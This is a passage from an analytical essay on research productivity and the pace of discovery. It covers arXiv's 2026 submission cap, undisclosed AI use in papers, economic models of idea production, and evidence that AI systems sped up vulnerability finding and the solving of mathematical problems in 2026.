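From October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider, moderators were seeing more "thin" papers on narrow subjects and more work that authors had artificially split into parts. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a relatively small share of authors submitted many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

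Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The limit of two papers may not have stopped the growth because it does not affect someone who submits one, and about two-thirds of the increase in Contaldi's data on mathematics came from a larger number of authors. A paper also counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can take turns. Dietterich may still be right about moderators' time, since a few people can cause much of the work without causing most of the growth.

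The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge the use of language models, according to Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*.

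Researchers probably use AI to write papers more often than they disclose. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford describes a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of more than a million published papers. Most papers with signs of AI-written text did not disclose AI use, even in journals that required it. The method could not distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had written outright.

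The mathematics data support the same conclusion. Submissions in August 2026 were 79% higher than a year before, whereas the earlier trend would have produced a rise of about 7%. The excess over the trend was therefore about 40% of that month's papers, but only 25% of papers acknowledged using AI. If AI explains the excess, many authors did not disclose that they used it. Part of the rise in acknowledgements since April may also come from authors becoming more willing to disclose how they were already using AI.

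### Why cheaper writing breaks the link

A paper used to be a rough sign of knowledge because it took a lot of work to produce. Suppose a researcher has 1,600 hours a year, each result takes 300 hours to find, and each paper takes 100 hours to write. The researcher produces four results and four papers a year. If AI cuts the writing to 10 hours per paper, and the researcher splits every result into two papers, they produce five results and ten papers a year. The number of papers rises by 150% and the number of results by 25%. Someone with no results could write 16 papers a year before the change and 160 after it.

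This problem was visible before the surge of 2026. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. In a notice quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, arXiv explained that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Ranjit Singh (2025) argued that the look of a scholarly paper no longer means what it once did.

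AI can also speed up the research itself, in which case some of the additional papers contain real discoveries. RMF24 reports that some AI-generated papers correctly solve known problems, including papers by people outside academic mathematics. A count of submissions doesn't distinguish these from papers that contribute little, so if the number of mathematics papers doubles, mathematical knowledge could be growing twice as fast as before or hardly any faster.

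Too many papers may even weaken the feedback through which knowledge produces more knowledge. The computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg, quoted in the Indian Express article *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, warns that researchers may build on false results from easily produced AI drafts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the best, and that AI sometimes explains its results very poorly. Even a correct proof helps later research only if a person or system can find it and understand it well enough to use it.

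## Research effort and the output of ideas

The number of papers does not show whether existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder, so economists compare research effort with progress in something researchers are trying to improve, such as chips, crop yields or the output of a whole economy. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the effort that produced it. A fixed number of researchers can sustain growth if research productivity holds steady as knowledge accumulates, but if it falls, growth depends on adding researchers.

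### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = a·S^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (usually the number of researchers), and a is a constant. This is the growth equation from the first section, with research effort as the outside input.

The power λ describes how progress depends on the number of people doing research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they help one another, for example by specialising. The power φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is 0, a researcher adds the same amount to A however advanced technology is. If φ is negative, each new researcher adds less because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.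 If φ is positive, each adds more because existing knowledge helps.

Such help may still be too weak to maintain a growth rate, because 5% of a large A is more than 5% of a small one. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g:

g = a·S^λ·A^(φ−1)

If research effort is fixed, φ has the same role as the power p in the first section. Growth is hyperbolic when φ is above 1 and exponential when φ equals 1. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls over time.

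Now suppose research effort grows at a rate n. Growing effort raises g, and advancing technology lowers it. As a percentage of itself, g changes at the rate

(dg/dt)/g = λn − (1−φ)·g

When g is high, the last term outweighs λn and g falls. When g is low, it rises. It settles where the two terms cancel:

g = λn/(1−φ)

With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing by 2% a year, technology ends up growing by 4% a year. A one-off doubling of the number of researchers would double technology's growth rate at first, but the rate would then fall back to 4%. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology's growth rate would fall towards zero, taking 50 years to get from 4% to 2%.

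The economist Paul Romer's influential 1990 model sets φ at 1, so growth should speed up whenever more people do research. But the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for 200 years despite a large increase in research spending, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recount in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a φ below 1 to explain this.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

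Jones later worked with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb to measure research productivity in individual fields. For *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they needed measures of effort and progress in each field.

| Field | Research effort | Output of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Research spending by chip companies | Percentage growth in transistors per chip |
| Crops | Spending on research into each crop | Percentage growth in yield per acre |
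| Medicine | Publications and clinical trials on each disease | Years of life saved by lower mortality |
| Firms | Each company's research spending | Growth in sales and other measures of the company's size |

When research effort is measured in money, dividing it by the average wage of skilled workers gives an approximate number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes the output of ideas for chips as a steady 35% a year with continuous compounding, equivalent to doubling every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers producing that growth rose more than 18-fold. An 18-fold rise over those 43 years is (ln 18)/43, or 6.7% a year. Since output per year did not change, research productivity fell by 6.7% a year, halving about every ten years.

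These figures also give an estimate of φ. A constant growth rate requires λn = (1−φ)g. With λ at 1, 1−φ is 6.7/35, or 0.19, so φ is about 0.8. If researchers duplicate much of one another's work and λ is only 0.5, φ is 0.9. Both values are below 1, so the growth of chips reinforced itself strongly but could not have kept its pace without a growing number of researchers. If that number had stopped growing in 2014, the equation with φ at 0.8 implies that the growth rate of transistor counts would have halved within 15 years. That assumes the counted researchers were responsible for all the progress.

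Research productivity also fell in the other fields. In medicine it fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity falls by 5.3% a year, so research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. They conclude in a VoxEU column, *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find*, that growth in rich countries will continue to slow unless research inputs keep rising. Clancy reviews this work and complementary evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and finds the same rise in effort across varied fields.

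### What counts as one idea

Nobody can count the ideas that went into a chip, so measured research productivity depends on how researchers define an idea. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, compares two definitions. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold, because the count was rising 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and it would be strange if doubling that density took no more people than the first doubling did.

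Both calculations are correct and consistent with the same φ. With λ at 1, the number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to A^φ, and the percentage each researcher adds is proportional to A^(φ−1). If A rises 1,155,546-fold and φ is 0.79, the number of transistors added per researcher rises 64,197-fold and the percentage falls 18-fold, so existing knowledge made it much easier to add a transistor but harder to add 1%. The percentage is the relevant figure for the claim that progress can continue at a constant percentage rate without more researchers. Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit is a convenient definition and that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" They also wrote a response to Guzey and his co-authors, who published it as an appendix to their essay.

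The value of φ also depends on how A is measured. If a chip with four times as many transistors is only twice as useful, a φ of 0.8 for transistors becomes 0.6 for usefulness. For the whole economy, a 5.3% yearly rise in effort and 2% growth in technology would give a φ of about −1.7. This figure and the one for chips use different scales, so comparing them does not show that chip research is the better investment. Raising A to any positive power can move φ closer to 1 or further from it, but never across it, so the conclusion that φ is below 1 is more robust than any particular estimate.

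However, the decline in research productivity does not appear on every scale, and this objection is a bigger problem for the medical results. Bloom and his co-authors measure medical progress in years of life because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady amount, and chips in percentages because transistor counts have risen by a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing whichever unit makes progress steady fixes the output of ideas in advance, so research productivity must fall if the number of researchers rises. With percentages, medical research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9. If life expectancy instead grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2. A logarithm is defensible, since the risk of dying climbs steeply with age and each extra year of life probably takes more work than the last. The study is also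 inconsistent in measuring crop yields in percentages, since they rose by steady amounts.

Effort is also hard to measure. Suppose research spending rises tenfold while skilled wages rise fivefold and consumer prices fourfold. Dividing spending by wages gives a twofold increase in effort, while dividing it by prices gives a 2.5-fold increase. Wages are the better choice for counting people, but if researchers earn more because they have become more skilled, the count understates the growth in effort. A chip company's budget may also pay for goals other than more transistors, such as lower power use, and an increase in such work would look like falling productivity. The medical measure has the weaknesses of any count of papers.

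### New fields and the evidence from patents

A more basic problem is that progress in any single technology may slow while people keep inventing new ones. Studying mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would have revealed nothing about the transistors that replaced them. Bloom agrees that individual fields slow down, and says the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this. He and his co-authors therefore rely on figures for the whole economy, where they measure the output of ideas by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and his co-authors consider this a terrible measure of innovation. It also reflects other things, including regulation and competition, so slow productivity growth need not mean a shortage of ideas.

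Fort and colleagues tried to determine whether research was producing fewer ideas or ideas were producing less growth by measuring ideas directly. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. In these data, too, research inputs roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat.

Fort and her co-authors found little sign that research was producing fewer ideas. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Earlier researchers had found a decline, and Fort and her co-authors also found one among publicly listed companies, but those companies hold a shrinking share of patents. Quality-weighted counts, such as those based on citations from other firms, rose in both groups. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% at the start of the period and about 39% at the end.

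The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The part of growth not predicted by firms' own patents did decline, especially after 2002. This may be because firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

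Patents, like papers, are an imperfect count of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and Fort and her co-authors acknowledge that these could be the ones that matter most for growth and have become harder to find. Their estimates do not establish that research spending causes more patents, because a firm may raise its research budget when it already has a promising invention. Their use of consumer prices to adjust research spending for inflation probably biases the results against their conclusion. Skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so patents per researcher would have risen more than patents per dollar.

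The larger difficulty is that patents per dollar and the chip figures measure different things. Patents per dollar measure new ideas per unit of effort, without dividing by the existing stock of ideas. In the idea production function with λ at 1, that ratio is proportional to A^φ, so it rises whenever φ is above 0. Growth sustains itself only if φ is at least 1, which would require patents per dollar to rise at least as fast as the stock of ideas. If the stock doubled while patents per dollar rose by 40%, φ would be about 0.5. The results of Fort and her co-authors are therefore good evidence against the idea that researchers are running out of things to invent, and they suggest that figures based on total factor productivity exaggerate the decline. But they are compatible with a φ below 1, and so with the finding that steady growth has needed more and more researchers.

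### Population and technology since the Ice Age

This section has so far treated research effort as an outside input. For most of history, though, it was part of a loop in which better technology fed more people and more people produced more inventions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years.

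The first of his model's two parts follows Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so if the population grows and technology does not, income per person falls. People have more surviving children when income is above a certain level and fewer when it is below, so the population adjusts until income returns to that level. Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. If 1% more people produce two-thirds of a percent more output, doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income.

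The other part is the idea production function, with the whole population as S. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. In the simplest version, λ and φ are both 1, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Population grows in step with technology, which gives

dP/dt = b·P²

where P is population and b is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with a power of 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

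The loop can work even when φ is below 1. In the general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power λ − (1−α)(1−φ), where α is the two-thirds from the example above. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, existing knowledge does not help inventors, but the power is 2/3 and growth still accelerates, entirely because the number of inventors grows.

Population figures alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Kremer notes that a φ of about 4, with no effect of population on technology, would produce the same curve. He rejects this explanation because growth later rose too little to fit it. With φ at 4, each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight, but growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and certainly did not exceed 3.5% in the twentieth. Combining the long record with modern growth rates,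 he estimates λ at 1.2 and φ at 0.4.

### How well the early data support acceleration

Kremer's main test relates the population growth rate in each period to the population at the start of that period. A straight line fitted to the data shows growth rising by about 0.52 percentage points for every billion people, and it accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares growth rates calculated from his population figures with the line's predictions.

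| Period | Population at the start | Actual growth per year | Predicted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| 2000–1000 BC | 27 million | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
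| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.59% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 billion | 0.87% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works well from 1500 to the 1960s but badly before that. Between 4000 BC and AD 1000 the population grew 38-fold, which should have raised the growth rate 38-fold, but the rate was 0.07% at the beginning and 0.09% after AD 1000. The overall fit is still close because the early growth rates are so near zero that almost any line through the later points on a chart would pass close to them.

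In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a more sophisticated method to total world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His model includes random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky run of inventions, whose effects carry over into later periods. When fitted to estimates going back to 10,000 BC, it implies that output would reach infinity at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. He did not offer the result as a forecast, and growth in recent decades has been slower than his model predicted.

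Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, disputed this reading of history the same year in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the figures for early population are mostly guesswork and too unreliable to show how growth rates changed over thousands of years. He also argued that such fits depend mostly on the surge in growth around the Industrial Revolution. Without it, the data are compatible with a few separate jumps, such as the start of farming, and roughly steady growth in between. If he is right, the record shows that growth can jump to a higher rate, but gives little reason to think that each increase in output caused the next.

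Kremer had anticipated some of these doubts. He points out that random errors would hide the relationship instead of creating it. If a population estimate for some date is too low, growth afterwards looks too fast, so small populations would appear to grow quickly. The relationship also appears in three other sets of estimates, and in data that start only in 200 BC. Growth also sped up before industry, from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and AD 1 and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. These averages are good evidence for acceleration over very long periods, but three are too few to distinguish a smooth curve from two jumps. Kremer's argument about random errors also does not cover errors that consistently run in one direction.

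Agreement between different sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share the same data. Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output.

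Estimates of early output are weaker still, because nobody recorded incomes. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong found a straight-line relation between the population growth rate and income per person for roughly 1850 to 1950, and used it to infer earlier incomes from population growth. The resulting output series cannot independently confirm Kremer's result, because any acceleration in the population figures reappears in it.

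Kremer has one test that does not rely on these series. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans arrived, and they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, and then by Australia. Tasmania came next; its people lacked even the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

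The chance that five regions would fall into this order at random is 1 in 120. But larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order without any effect of population. Kremer's model fits the size of the differences less well than their order. When he sets it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, while he estimates the actual density was 0.36.

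### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, all electrical engineers, fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were presumably joking about the date, but the acceleration was real. By Kremer's figures, the population of 1500 took about 290 years to double, then about 120 years to double again, and then about 60. At that pace the next doubling would have taken some 30 years, but it took more than 40.

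Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since roughly halved. War, famine and disease had interrupted growth before, but this time it slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Women had about five children on average around 1960 and now have a little over two.

Kremer's full model predicts such a turn. Population cannot adjust instantly to better technology, because people can have only so many children. While technology advanced slowly, population kept up and income per person barely rose. As the number of inventors grew, technology eventually advanced faster than population could follow, and income began to climb. Above a certain income, families have fewer children. Economists give several reasons: with higher wages, parents give up more income when they spend time on children, women in particular have more to gain from paid work, and parents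 invest more in each child's education. Past that point, further growth in output lowers population growth instead of raising it, as it did during the acceleration.

Technology did not stop advancing when this happened, because research effort can grow faster than population. Bloom and his co-authors consider it necessary for US research effort to double every 13 years, which is growth of 5.3% a year, several times the growth rate of the population. Countries can achieve such growth by moving a larger share of their people into research, and the world can do so by educating people who previously had no chance to become researchers. Both sources run out eventually, since the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%.

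After that, technology growth depends on population growth. With Kremer's λ of 1.2 and φ of 0.4, technology grows in the long run at twice the rate of population, so population growth of 1% a year supports 2% growth in technology. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero, although the level of technology keeps rising. The old loop would return only if extra output again produced extra researchers, through more births or through AI systems that can do research.

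## The rate of discoveries since AI began to contribute

AI systems that can do research add to research effort much as extra researchers would, so discoveries should arrive faster. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still remark that language models had memorised almost everything and discovered nothing. By the summer of 2026 they had made many discoveries. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for the effect in public records. They published the results that August in a note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*

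### How Cunningham and Rush looked for a change

Cunningham and Rush count as a discovery any advance in public knowledge, including a more efficient algorithm. They plotted every record they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought AI might begin to have a visible effect. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, so the count doesn't rely on companies' announcements and includes discoveries people made sooner with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain despite their checks.

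Many of their records use a fixed list or scoring rule, which avoids the main weakness of paper counts, that easier writing can inflate them. If a mathematician publishes a list of open problems, splitting a solution into three papers still removes only one problem from the list, and a paper with no result removes none. Experts also chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. A scoring rule, such as the time a program takes to do a set task on a set machine, is just as hard to inflate. Paper counts can also miss a change. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found only weak signs of acceleration in paper counts in June 2026, outside AI research itself.

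These measures also have drawbacks. They suit fields where answers are easy to check, and Cunningham and Rush point out that most scientists' work can't be judged by a single number. A famous list of problems may go years without a solution, so a real change in the rate can take a long time to show.

### Software vulnerabilities

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The figures in the last column of the table are projections based on the same pace continuing for the rest of 2026.

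| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Of these, credited to AI | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 | 11 times |
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

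The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers software of all kinds, had recorded as many vulnerabilities by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 pace. For OpenSSL and cURL, AI accounts for most of the increase. For Firefox and Microsoft, the share credited to AI is small, perhaps because finders did not mention AI, or because fear of AI led companies to spend more on ordinary searches.

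The more serious categories generally rose less. cURL is an exception, although its numbers are small. Its flaws above the lowest severity grade rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have used. The additional flaws may matter less than earlier ones. But attackers often start using a flaw months after its disclosure and need only a few that work, so the number they use is a poor measure of how many important flaws researchers find.

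A surge like this can fade even if the searchers stay just as effective. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, its programmers add 100 a year, and searchers find and fix a tenth of the flaws each year. They find 100 a year, so the total stays level. If AI lets them find half of the flaws each year, they find 500 in the first year, then 300, 200 and 150, and the number falls back towards 100. The software ends up safer, with about a fifth as many hidden flaws as before.

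### Open problems in mathematics up to August

Cunningham and Rush concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated, but their evidence was weak because the best-known lists are short.

| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 | Of these, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's, 1900 | 28, counting parts separately | 12 | 0 |
| Stephen Smale's, 1998 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
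| The Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's, 2018 | 101, counting parts separately | 16, one of them only half solved | 2 |

Green's list comes closest to showing a change. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year, and three more in 2026 by mid-August. If solutions still arrived independently at the earlier rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about 11%.

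The mathematician Paul Erdős left far more problems, and the number of solutions to them rose in 2024 and again in 2026. But Cunningham and Rush had to date the solutions from the papers that a website cites for each one, and the site's founder, Thomas Bloom, warns against using its records this way. They also could not explain the 2024 rise, which makes it harder to attribute all of the 2026 rise to AI.

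### Seven records of better algorithms

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithms and optimization.

| Record | What counts as progress | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Less time to train a small language model to a set error on set hardware | Five contributions credited to AI, a small share of the total gain |
| CIFAR-10 | Less time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
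| Hutter Prize | A smaller compressed copy of a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | A faster commercial solver for planning problems on the same machine | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Better solutions to a public library of such problems | Most active in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | A higher chess rating against a frozen opponent | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
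| Matrix multiplication | A lower exponent, explained below | Down by only 0.0024 since 2010 |

Some of these records could hardly have shown an effect from AI by August. Gurobi publishes one release a year, and the latest in the data dates from 2025. The Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent normally go years without a new record. Stockfish is better evidence because a third party tests every new version in 20,000 games. Its rating kept rising at the same pace as before. The nanoGPT record is ambiguous. Progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since, so AI may have helped without anyone reporting it.

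### The proofs of September to November

Major mathematical results followed within weeks of the note. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can guarantee even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless P equals NP. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of code in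 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day.

Few people had expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a survey in which experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

These proofs raise the number of solved Millennium problems from one to three. Smale's list includes both problems and also asks for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, an efficient method whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. OpenAI published one in November, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported. Mathematicians had solved four of Smale's problems without AI since 1998, and in 2026 they solved four more with it. At the old rate, four or more solutions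 in one year would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 years, so the evidence that mathematics has accelerated is no longer weak.

The October release also includes a success rate, which scattered announcements never do. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and solved just over 9% of them, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that only 127 of the papers came with Lean code at first. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the others.

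Cunningham and Rush's conclusion about algorithms needs a smaller correction. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method. The record is the lowest power of n known to suffice when n is very large. The October release lowered it from 2.371 to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the six improvements since 2010 combined. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 before. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a second OpenAI paper, which proves that no exact method can do better, so this improvement to the record is the last.

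The new method is not yet faster at any size that people use, and neither is October's improvement to the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the improved transform's running time as n times log n raised to a power just below 1, with about thirteen nines after the decimal point. For a trillion data points, that saves less than one step in a trillion. According to Andreas Maier, OpenAI cut the number of steps further in November, to about n times the square root of log n. Whether that helps in practice depends on the constant factors that such formulas leave out.

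The other records in the note measure practical speed or quality, and none of these proofs directly changes them. METR had published no update by 22 November, so the figures for vulnerabilities, speed runs and solvers are still those from August.

### Why some fields accelerated more than others

Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent more on some kinds of discovery. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million worth of access to one model for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Spending also explains some of the mathematical discoveries. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, OpenAI used more than 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

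Most of the October results took much less computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average one took as much as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model failed on about ten problems for each one it solved, so if failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had already spent a great many tokens on nanoGPT and achieved little. The amount of computing used is therefore at most part of the explanation.

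AI may also be better suited to some fields than to others. It helps mathematics that a computer can check a proof, but a computer can also time a training run or score a chess engine, so easy checking cannot fully explain the difference. Cunningham and Rush say they are puzzled by it. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known solutions to all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing.

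Secrecy could explain part of the puzzle. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public models help with building frontier language models. Even results that companies intend to publish can be delayed for weeks. On 9 September, OpenAI's model produced a proof that Yang–Mills theories, which describe forces between particles, exist in a rigorous sense. The company withheld the proof until it finished a Lean version on 16 October. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complains that the announcement gave few details, and it did. A sudden jump in published results can therefore come from steadier progress that outsiders couldn't see.

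Poor data can also hide an acceleration. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication shows, as a step in its argument, that a circuit checking a list for repeated entries needs a number of logic gates that grows faster than the list. Computer scientists had sought this result since the early 1970s, but OpenAI did not announce it. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and Zamir thinks it may matter more than the theorem in the title, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Any count of discoveries based on titles or announcements would have missed it.

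### A burst or a lasting rise

The surge in mathematics could fade, like the one in the example of hidden flaws, if AI is mostly clearing a backlog. OpenAI gave its model thousands of problems that had accumulated over decades. Trying the same model again on the problems it failed to solve would probably yield much less. One user Mowshowitz quotes had already solved some of the October problems with publicly available models, so part of the backlog was unsolved only because no one had tried those models on it.

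AI has also led people to publish their own work sooner. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the Unique Games proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Hurried publication increases the number of results this year partly by including work that would otherwise have appeared next year.

However, each new model has been able to clear more of the backlog. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major problems in August, and that Noam Brown of OpenAI said attempts at others had failed. The company began training another model on 28 August. By 21 September that model had solved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.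 It proved only a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude proved in full six weeks later. Bursts this close together amount to a higher rate of discovery for as long as better models keep arriving, which depends on continued spending on chips and research.

The record is too short to show how long that will be. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged the models to be at about the level of contest problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. AI solved its first prominent open problem in May. January was therefore too early to expect a break in mathematics, and only about seven months of data follow May.

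Measuring the rate of discoveries over a longer period will require new lists of problems, because only ten of Smale's problems remain and the rate at which people solve them must eventually fall, however capable AI becomes. New problems may also become harder to collect. The Week reports that some mathematicians have stopped ending papers with open conjectures for fear that AI will solve them first. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer list that should help, in which mathematicians have sorted unsolved problems by importance in advance so that solving a minor problem does not count as much as solving a major one.

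### Whether discoveries lead to faster discovery

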